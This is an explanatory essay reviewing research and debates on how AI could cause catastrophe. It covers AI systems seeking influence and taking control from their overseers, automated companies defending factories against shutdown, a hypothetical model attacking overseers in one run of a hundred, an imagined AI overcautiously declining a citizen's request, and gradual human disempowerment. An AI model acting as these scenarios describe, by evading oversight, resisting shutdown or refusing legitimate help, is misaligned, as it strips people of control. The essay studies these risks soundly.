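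Their coding tasks used software tests that a program either passes or fails. If a model fails a test in a fraction q of its attempts, its average squared error is q. Squared bias makes up q<sup>2</sup> of this error and variance makes up q(1 − q), so the incoherence is 1 − q.

| Share of attempts that fail | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
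| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

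Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

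Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This fits with taking over the world requiring a long series of actions. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step and never recovers, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps (0.99<sup>100</sup>). But agents can correct themselves. In the study, averaging several answers reduced variance, and the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to do the same. They note that averaging is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo its actions and start again.

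The study is weak evidence against deliberate takeover attempts because variation between runs doesn't rule out a consistent goal within one run, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose a model attacked its overseers in one run out of a hundred. On a test of whether it left them alone, it would score as 99 per cent incoherent, even if it planned each attack carefully and pursued it to the end. Ten thousand runs would still include about a hundred attacks.

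The tasks also had clear right answers, so the models had little chance to learn a wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers specify the objective badly, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink, which is the problem Marklund and colleagues describe. Hägele and colleagues' study supports the accident picture for the long, difficult tasks people gave AI models in 2025, and it undermines the assumption that more intelligent machines will automatically have steadier goals. It doesn't show what a much more capable system would do with a bad objective.

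### When a person supplies the goal

An AI doesn't need goals of its own to contribute to a deliberate catastrophe. Tarsney describes *language agents*, systems in which a person states an objective in ordinary words, a language model makes a plan, and software carries it out and adjusts it as results come in. If the person's objective is to seize power, the person and the software together could look for a way round each obstacle, as a power-seeking machine would.

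Most objections to Bostrom's argument don't help here. Gallow and Thorstad doubt that an AI would want to dominate people, but some people clearly do. The harm also doesn't require a badly specified objective. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an AI that maximised the exact opposite of the designer's preferences would typically do far more harm than one with an arbitrary objective. An enemy who knows what people value can try to destroy it, while a machine with a strange goal would destroy it only where it was useful or in the way.

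The incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found would hinder a dictator using AI as much as an AI with goals of its own, since both would need the AI to follow a plan consistently. But Hitler needed thousands of officials and policemen to carry out his aims, and someone with sufficiently capable and obedient AI agents would need far fewer.

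## How could AI bring about catastrophe with no system aiming at it?

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

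Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the crash to show what people miss when they divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person with bad intentions acts or a system malfunctions. They add *structural risk*, which comes from how actors are placed relative to one another rather than from one actor's malice or one device's fault. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow. In effect they apply the replacement test, because they expect the risk in such cases to stay about the same even if one person behaves differently.

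AI can also create structural risk where there was none. Suppose it helps a country track its rival's missile submarines. The rival may fear that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, and so may shoot first in a crisis, even though both governments only want to defend themselves and no AI takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with Europe's railways in 1914. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped start the First World War, although historians still argue about how much.

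A commenter on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* remarks that "structural" tends to suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. It would be a mistake to conclude that about the Uber case, because particular people turned off a brake. Young's critics made the same complaint about sweatshops.

### Getting what people can measure

The Uber crash killed one person. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes in two parts how bad incentives could do far more damage once machines are very good at following them.

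The first part is about the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Suppose one policing policy in a thousand works by making people afraid to report crimes, and that it lowers the number of reported crimes more than any policy that reduces crime itself. A police chief who tries ten policies has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Software that tries 5,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding it, and will then recommend it unless somebody notices what it does.

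Christiano imagines this happening throughout society. Companies learn to profit by manipulating their customers. Investors who want to do good with their money end up with advisers who only make them feel they have done good. For a while people can correct the targets, but eventually the corrections become too complicated and people hand that job to machines too. Those machines also learn by trial and error to score well on something measurable. He calls this "going out with a whimper". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while.

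The second part, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that do well in training, and a system that seeks influence will do well because that gets people to use it. Christiano doesn't know how often such systems would arise. They would be useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack left people unable to recover if many automated systems failed at once. They would then gain more by taking control than by cooperating.

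The first part belongs with the institutional explanations, because it repeats the factory inspectors' problem with a much more powerful search for ways to score well. No machine in it has to seek power. The second part belongs with the goal-directed explanations, because these systems look for another way to gain influence when people try to suppress them. It differs from Bostrom's picture in that there are many such systems and they don't need a common plan. The first part also sets up the second, because by the time the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, people depend on automated companies, police and armies and can't simply switch them off.

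### The Production Web

Four of the extinction stories in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* are the same story with some details changed.

The first version starts with software that helps managers and turns out to do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. Highly automated companies in mining, building and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous payoffs.

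The companies now make deals too quickly for banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to follow the companies' activity. Nobody can easily take the companies to court, because they sell people wonderful things at very low prices. By the time people realise that the companies aren't working for humanity, nobody can close the factories, because they are too well defended and too many people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

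| Version | What companies automate first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies bypass the banks, and regulators lose track |
| 1b | Engineering | The same |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate too. Regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to lenient countries, and strict ones relax their rules or fall behind |
| 1d | Bargaining | AI-run organisations win people over with free houses and food before governments can agree on a response |

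Version 1d takes a couple of years instead of decades, but people die of the same shortages in all four versions. Critch stresses that the ending doesn't depend on who does what, or when. Saving the managers' jobs in version 1a might lead to version 1b instead. The competitive pressure to produce more and faster is the same in every version.

Critch calls such a process *robust* as well as agent-agnostic, because it recovers from interruptions. A company that keeps its managers for an extra year comes under pressure to catch up, like the straggler on the walk to the restaurant. Unlike the friends on that walk, who all want to get there, the companies in the Production Web share only the wish not to fall behind, and nobody wants the oxygen to run out.

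The four stories share an author and an ending, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate pieces of evidence for that ending. Competition explains fairly well why companies would automate, but less well why nobody could stop them from using up the oxygen. To explain that, Critch needs companies with defended factories, run by software whose real objectives nobody can read. A company that defends its factory against people trying to close it does well on the obstacle test. One commenter called the essay a distraction for a similar reason, arguing that the biggest problems do involve agents. Another praised it for showing that no agent has to take over the whole world.

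Both are partly right. None of the companies is trying to kill people, but many of them pursue a goal that they couldn't achieve if people regained control. DuPont's managers were in a similar position when they kept regulators from learning about PFOA. So the story requires goal-directed systems, but none of them has to plan the catastrophe. Whether companies run by faithful AI would behave the same way is a separate question.

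### A war that starts by mistake

Critch also tells a much shorter story in which two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons. In one version, the system automatically launches an all-out attack if it detects an attack. In the other, officials watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate. A system malfunctions, and in both versions the war that follows kills everyone.

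This is an accident, since a machine made an error. It is also structural, because the error would have been harmless if the two countries hadn't been threatening to destroy each other. Suppose each country's system has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a false alarm, and every false alarm starts a war. The chance of war within a century is 18 per cent (1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>). If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, it would fall to 2 per cent. Diplomats could achieve the same reduction by agreeing on a delay and a hotline that exposed nine false alarms in ten before anyone fired. With both measures, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent.

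The versions with and without officials may differ more than Critch allows. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Another officer might have passed on the warning as genuine. Still, an official ordered to retaliate can hesitate, while a machine will do so only if someone has designed it to.

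### Six claims about losing influence

The Production Web ends with companies that defend themselves against people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower catastrophe in which no AI has to resist anybody. *Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without a coordinated takeover. Their argument has six steps:

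1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
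5. Each system affects the others, so trouble in one can make trouble in the rest worse.
6. If they all drift, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues call any system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, so they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI.

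About 60 per cent of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of demand. Companies make what people will pay for, and people can pay because companies need their work. AI could break this circle, because companies can copy an AI worker, run it all night and pay it no minimum wage. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI seems likely to take, leaving employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI. In one simulation in the paper, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so good pay wouldn't mean the danger had passed.

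A rich economy could still leave people short of food. Suppose it produces 100 units a year and people decide how to spend 70 of them. AI then raises output to 2,000, but people decide how to spend only 100. They have over 40 per cent more to spend, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70 per cent to 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. If land goes to buyers in proportion to their spending, people's share of the land falls by the same amount, and they will have less food unless farmers grow fourteen times as much per hectare. If people can no longer meet their basic needs, their disempowerment is *absolute*.

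Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats everyone badly has to worry about a coup or a revolt. If most tax revenue comes from AI companies and machines do the policing, the government has less reason to worry. Elections may continue, but politicians will increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

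Harmful cultural movements have been limited by their need for people to believe their ideas and pass them on, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a movement going, and could test new versions of it much faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now reproduce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people made it famous, so it is only a small sign of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

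Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another shifts the problem between them. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their income just when it had stopped depending on them for taxes. If the government also protected them from AI propaganda, it would gain more control over what they believed. Giving voters more power over the government would help only if AI hadn't already shaped what they wanted. Companies that profited from automation could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did.

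### What protects people once nobody needs them?

There is plenty of historical evidence for some of these steps, since companies do capture regulators and governments do harm their citizens. But we can't use history to test the third step in its strong form, because every harmful institution so far has needed people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence limited how bad things could get, since people kept some influence and a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI might remove that limit by letting institutions run without people.

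Needing people has restrained institutions, but only weakly. Leopold needed villagers to collect rubber, China's government needed peasants to grow grain and slave traders needed live captives, yet millions of these people died. At best, needing people in general gives an institution a reason not to kill all of them, but not a reason to treat them well or to spare any particular group.

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. The comparison is apt, but it also counts against part of their argument, because the farm depends entirely on its cattle and they still have no influence. Being needed gives people influence mainly because they can organise and refuse, which cattle can't. Workers can strike, soldiers can mutiny and taxpayers can hide their money. The third step would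 therefore be better if it said that AI threatens to make refusal useless, since employers have no reason to negotiate with strikers if a strike doesn't stop production.

The nearest precedents are *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments can be less responsive because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But several oil monarchies also give ordinary citizens free health care and secure jobs, and Norway, which already had strong institutions and still taxed its people, remained a democracy after it found oil. Every oil state also needs human soldiers and officials. So these cases suggest which way a government's incentives would move if it needed nobody, but they don't show how far.

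Some writers doubt that people would lose their power for good. *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI even if corporations run by AI controlled much of the economy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegating decisions isn't enough to disempower people permanently. People may keep the right to overrule a machine, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe has to explain how all of these would fail and why people couldn't rebuild them.

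One explanation, from Sahoo (2026) in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, is that institutions under constant pressure to deal with visible crises start to skip human deliberation because they see it as slow and expensive. Each time, the people who could have done the work get less practice or leave, until nobody is left who could take the decisions back. In Sahoo's simulations, this becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some standard safeguards. Those numbers follow from the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not forecasts. The loss of skill is more plausible, because people do forget how to do things they have stopped doing.

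People might also fail to notice that they are losing control, since each decision to delegate can make sense by itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has no central authority and no agreed goals, so there is no single place where it could lose control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to lose work first to teams of humans and AI, rather than to machines alone, in which the humans may be deferring to the AI more than they realise.

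The same outcome could come about without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to overrule an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, and argues that a single system obliged to look after people's welfare could still find it rational to erode their influence. So if people gradually lost control, we couldn't tell from that alone whether competition or one system's goal was responsible.

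### Many smaller disasters

Disempowerment could be peaceful and even comfortable for a long time, but other writers expect a series of disasters. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which a superintelligent machine causes one sudden catastrophe, from *accumulative* risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

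Her example, set in 2040, combines problems that might each have been manageable alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another go to war.

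Connections between systems can make it much more likely that they all fail together. Suppose electricity, finance, hospitals, communications and food supplies each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in 100,000. Now suppose the other four depend on electricity and fail only during a blackout, when each has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing. The chance of losing all five is then about 0.6 per cent (0.1 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>), more than 600 times as high, even though each of those four now has only a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year.

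Losing all five for a while would not end humanity. People have recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, not that it can become permanent, and some people live far from any electricity grid. Her scenario also includes someone with an aim. She describes the cyberattack as orchestrated, so somebody wanted the blackouts, even if they didn't want what followed.

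Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a more general reason why separate harms might add up. Some would damage society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could use up the money and staff needed for the next one, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people, who could do most to help, might not notice the problem because they live in gated communities that shield them from it, and disinformation could prevent everyone else from agreeing on what it was.

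Bales assumes at the start that no AI has the unlimited ambitions of Bostrom's examples, and he claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. The crisis could end with a few people holding nearly all the power, or with AI systems making most decisions while competing on behalf of different groups. Years of damage that no AI had planned could also let a power-seeking AI succeed where it would fail today. A system that already ran half the economy would need less skill to seize the rest, and a weakened society would be slower to stop it.

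### How little skill would it take?

Ihor Kendiukhov argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) that people imagine brilliant machines because they assume the humans opposing the machines would be fairly competent. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) One of his real examples of carelessness comes from OpenAI, where a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward. The people rating its answers had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

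In Kendiukhov's main scenario, AI systems slightly more capable than people work with human sympathisers on a deadly virus. The work is slow, and some of it appears in public blog posts. The people who notice can't stop it, and those who could are busy or have decided that the warnings are exaggerated. He also imagines companies leaving out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2 per cent, and politicians ordering a laboratory to turn off its safeguards.

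In the virus scenario, plenty of people and machines aim at harm, and the incompetence explains why they succeed. This makes the scenario closer to Carlsmith's argument than to Critch's. The missing safeguard, by contrast, could let a disaster happen that nobody wanted. One commenter doubts that such clumsy disasters would kill everyone, because weaker AI systems might first do enough damage to stop chip factories and research laboratories, leaving survivors with no way to build anything more dangerous. Another hopes that a bad near miss would make organisations more careful. This has happened in some industries, but NASA lost *Columbia* even after losing *Challenger*.

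Handling AI competently might not prevent catastrophe either. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano describes a society that handles AI more competently than he expects but still ends up worse off than he expects, because making AI do what people want is harder than he expects. He doesn't offer the story as a prediction, and puts it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points.

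### Are real markets too slow and too regulated?

The Production Web scenario depends on companies automating whenever it would make them more efficient. A reader who admired Critch's essay found this the least convincing part. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to dealing with machines. Laws also require human doctors, pilots and judges, regardless of what machines could do.

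How much this helps depends on how much growth a company loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose a fully automated company grows by 10 per cent a year, and a careful one that keeps people in control of important decisions grows by 9.5 per cent. If they start out equal, the careful company will still be 80 per cent as big as its rival after fifty years. Competition this weak leaves plenty of time for laws, habits or public opinion to protect it. But if human control cuts the careful company's growth to 5 per cent, it will be only a tenth as big as its rival after fifty years. Critch's story therefore works only if human control comes to slow growth a lot, which it might if machines could negotiate a contract in a second and people took a week to approve it.

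Critch's version 1c partly answers the point about regulation. In it, governments do regulate, but they lose business to more lenient countries. This happens, and Young's clothing factories are an example, but it doesn't always happen. Critch himself cites research that found competition sometimes raises standards. A large country can also bar companies from selling to its citizens unless they follow its rules, which works as long as the companies want those customers.

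Rival armies are harder to regulate than companies because no world government exists to restrain them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Each side can sincerely take this position and still end up with the weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some comfort from past agreements between rivals, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted thirty years until the United States withdrew. A treaty to keep people in control of armies would have to last for as long as machines could make military decisions faster than people.

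## If every AI served its owner faithfully, would the danger remain?

If engineers learned to build AI that always does what its owner wants, that would remove the danger Carlsmith describes, in which machines seek power nobody meant them to have. Critch thinks competition between the owners could still destroy humanity, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if each machine did its own job correctly. Other researchers expect faithful AI to prevent nearly all of this, because people would hear about the problem in time and have very capable help in solving it. The two accounts of AI risk disagree most clearly here, since only one predicts that the danger would remain if every AI were faithful.

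### Where would a faithful company betray its shareholders?

Christiano put this question to Critch in the comments on Critch's 2021 essay. Christiano accepted much of the Production Web story, agreeing that a company run by faithful AI would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that it would do this for its shareholders, who would eventually receive the proceeds. He asked which decision by such a company would leave them without food or oxygen. If oxygen were running out, he argued, a faithful chief executive would work as hard to secure it as to build factories, and would have warned the board long before.

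Critch answered with a story in which an automated chief executive obeys its board throughout. At first it meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Each board wants the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law doesn't help.

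Christiano considered this machine a central example of an unfaithful one. An agent that takes someone's property and returns it only if the owner checks every day isn't serving the owner. Neither is an agent that knows its actions will kill people and behaves well only while those people can watch.

Critch and Christiano were partly using the word "aligned" differently. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning is fair if small errors build up, but a mostly faithful AI would also help its owner find and correct them. A reader guessed that the real disagreement was about checking what AIs do. Christiano may expect checking an AI to become much harder as it becomes more capable, while Critch may expect checking to stay easy but become too slow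 for a company that has to compete.

### Would the ruthless outgrow everyone else?

Critch's story depends on companies that neglect people outgrowing companies that don't. Christiano doubted that this would happen quickly, because someone who cares about human flourishing can still invest nearly all their money now and spend it later. Suppose investors on average save 99 per cent of their income and one of them saves 95 per cent. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times as large, that investor's share of it will have fallen by about 31 per cent (10,000<sup>0.95/0.99 − 1</sup> ≈ 0.69). Christiano put the loss at about half, but either way the investor would still be rich.

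Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a faction that cares only about efficiency grows too gradually to alarm anyone. A pulls ahead, and B lets a similar faction grow in order to keep up. The two factions then cooperate better than A and B do, and eventually overwhelm both. Christiano asked why the faction had been better at gaining influence, when people with other values could have invested just as hard.

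He tested the idea on American and Chinese widget makers. For Critch to be right, the two industries would have to cooperate better than the two countries do, perhaps by sharing manufacturing secrets. But an American firm that gave its secrets to Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition would weed out firms like it. Charging as much as possible for the secrets would make a firm prosper and would also benefit the United States. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might negotiate well enough to offer each other lower prices when both gained. That is plausible, but such a deal is ordinary trade and doesn't explain why the owners on both sides would end up with nothing.

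Critch argued that the production web as a whole could be misaligned with humanity while each part served the people dealing with it well enough that they let it keep running. The danger therefore depends on how badly a machine can behave before its owner switches it off, and Critch expects owners to accept anything that keeps them competitive.

The exchange ended without a concrete example of the cooperation that would let the factions win, and Critch said he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post. He and Christiano also left open how far companies would delay using an AI until it was reliable, partly because confidentiality agreements cover so much of what companies plan. But Critch agreed with another commenter that his story depends on both a failure to make AI do what people want and a failure to coordinate, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people greatly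 reduced either one. This is a large concession, because it means faithful AI would remove most of the danger in his own example.

Critch still thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct this century because rival cultures gradually gave up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single system would take over. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought the first figure was hard to reconcile with AI that served its owners faithfully. He argued that governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that the nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another. AI advisers would warn governments that they were about to die, and a handful of those governments could force a slowdown.

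One reader tried to construct a scenario in which faithful AI would not prevent a war. In this scenario, leaders see that their AI systems excel at many things and wrongly assume this includes handling military crises. The systems sincerely recommend threatening instant retaliation, and each side's threat sets off the other's. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand so much over to systems so bad at forecasting a war. He may be right, but the example shows that a faithful AI can still give terrible advice.

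### Who would the machines be working for?

The argument resumed in 2025, in the discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that he still doubted people would lose control if developers could make AI faithful at little extra cost. He argued that people would at least ask their AI what would happen under a proposed way of running a company or a government, and would choose something else if the answer was that they would lose all their power. In his view this requires little cooperation, because each shareholder or minister only has to want to keep their own power.

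Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, examined the paper's claims about the economy, culture and the state. He argued that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI workers earned wages, they would save little, because companies could quickly make more of them, which would push their pay down to the cost of running them. People with money would still decide which films and ideas sold. Davidson also could not see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose their power with truthful advisers warning them.

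He also questioned whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. He argued that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a faithful and wiser machine could be a grave mistake. That is a good point about decisions people can take back, but when they can't, a good outcome depends on the machine being as faithful and wise as they believed.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. He expects the AI to serve those organisations, whose interests match people's much less well than they seem to. Even a prime minister or a chief executive spends much of the day doing what the institution requires. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which grew out of medieval customs offices. Kings once had a large say in what those offices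 collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects money in the King's name, but he no longer decides what happens to it. Shareholders might similarly end up owning AI companies only in name.

One reader objected that English kings hardly lost power gradually, since Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament and James II was deposed. This does look more like a takeover. But the example still counts against Davidson's argument about capital, because it shows that a legal title can last for centuries after its holders lose the power that came with it.

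Kulveit also imagined a worried citizen asking a wise and harmless AI for help. The AI would agree that people were losing control and that only massive reform of the government could prevent this. Then it would explain that it couldn't advise on destabilising the government, which would be illegal, and offer mental health tips instead.

Greenblatt thought the people at the top would never set up an organisation's AI to serve its mission rather than themselves. Kulveit's strongest answer to Davidson is on this point. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, the politicians may end up just signing what it gives them. If it serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and both the citizens and the rest of the state would fight that. Being faithful to its owner is a clear instruction for a household robot but not for a government's AI, because a government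 has no single owner.

### Good advice that people don't take

Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, was torn between Greenblatt's optimism and what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that gives them what they want won't supply it. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief can have an AI that respects this preference, and may end up miserable or dead even though the AI always obeyed. Developers could build an AI that favoured people's more considered wishes, but it would then be changing its owner's mind as well as carrying out the owner's wishes.

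Byrnes also pointed out that some problems need nearly everyone to take good advice. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty against giving up human oversight and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, similarly thought that even if everyone had a completely faithful AI representative, the representatives might not solve important collective problems in people's favour. But he accepted that they would start working on those problems for their owners. He thought the difficulty of coordination mattered most, because if coordinating is too hard, people may see the danger coming and still fail to avoid it.

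One defender of the paper imagines two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep Team B's people in charge. If only the stronger team survives, the defender expects Team A to survive but its people to have lost power.

Greenblatt replied that if B's AI is faithful, it can gather power exactly as A's does and leave B's people to decide what to do with it, so keeping them in charge puts B at almost no disadvantage. If it isn't faithful yet, B has to stop and fix it. He supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that a month's work has an even chance of success. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead (a chance of one in three) and the work succeeds, so its chance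 of winning falls from a half to a sixth. This is a large setback, but it happens only once, and it happens because B's AI was unfaithful.

The calculation supports Greenblatt only if B needs to do the month's work just once. If B has to check its AI again after every upgrade, it loses time with each check, and its chance of keeping up shrinks.

Greenblatt argues that some people would stay in control and could cheaply keep the others alive, though he doesn't claim that everyone would do well. He estimates that feeding all of humanity costs about 1 per cent of the world's output today, and would cost a smaller share of a much richer economy. An opponent pointed out that food is a low bar, and that investors would prefer a company staffed only by machines to one that also had to pay people. Greenblatt accepted that nearly everyone might lose their job.

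*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that stories of gradual decline leave out how people react. They include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that slows the decline, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. People may resist long before an adviser tells them to. But Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. They might therefore rebel against a harmless use of AI and welcome a dangerous one.

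### Bargaining with a partner that no longer needs people

Some economists and AI executives hope that people and AI will go on needing each other, so that both keep gaining from cooperation. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this hope formally. In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and their welfare is 1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>, where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so with AI's help they are as well off as before if they get a share of 1/s. For example, if AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

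An AI that doesn't care about people will share resources with them only to keep them working. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. If it gives them a fraction x of the full output, it keeps 1 − x, so it gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ.

| What the AI could produce alone | Most it would give up for people's help | Could people be as well off as before? (need: 25%) |
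|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Yes |
| 70% | 30% | Yes, just |
| 80% | 20% | No |
| 100% | 0% | No |

Making the AI more powerful doesn't change the table by itself, because the AI's output with people and its output without them rise in the same proportion. The gains from trade disappear when the AI stops needing people. Similarly, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

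Even in the first two rows, people may not get what they need. If a 10 per cent share is enough to keep them working, and a breakdown would leave them still worse off, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer little more than 10 per cent. Their welfare then falls from 0.63 before AI to 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 0.33, a loss of about half, even though they are still indispensable.

In the model, institutions can protect people by penalising mistreatment. Suppose an AI that no longer needs anyone produces 100, and courts and regulators can impose a penalty of 30. The AI will give up a quarter of its output, 25, to avoid losing 30. If its output grows to 1,000 and the penalty stays at 30, a quarter is 250, so it will accept the penalty. For institutions to keep working, the penalty they can impose has to grow with the AI's output.

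The result also depends on how much people need. If their resources became ten times more productive over the same period, they would need only 2.5 per cent, or 25 out of 1,000, and a penalty of 30 would still protect them. Mohseni accepts that growth could make people's needs easier to meet in this way, but doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

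The AI in this model has goals of its own, but the model is also relevant to AI that simply obeys. If AI is only a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and people's welfare depends on how much the controllers care about them. If a law still binds after ordinary people have lost their leverage, the same question arises about how much its enforcers care about them. Controlling the supply of chips doesn't protect everyone either. In the model, a small group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere stays well off for a long time, while everyone else comes to depend on that group's goodwill.

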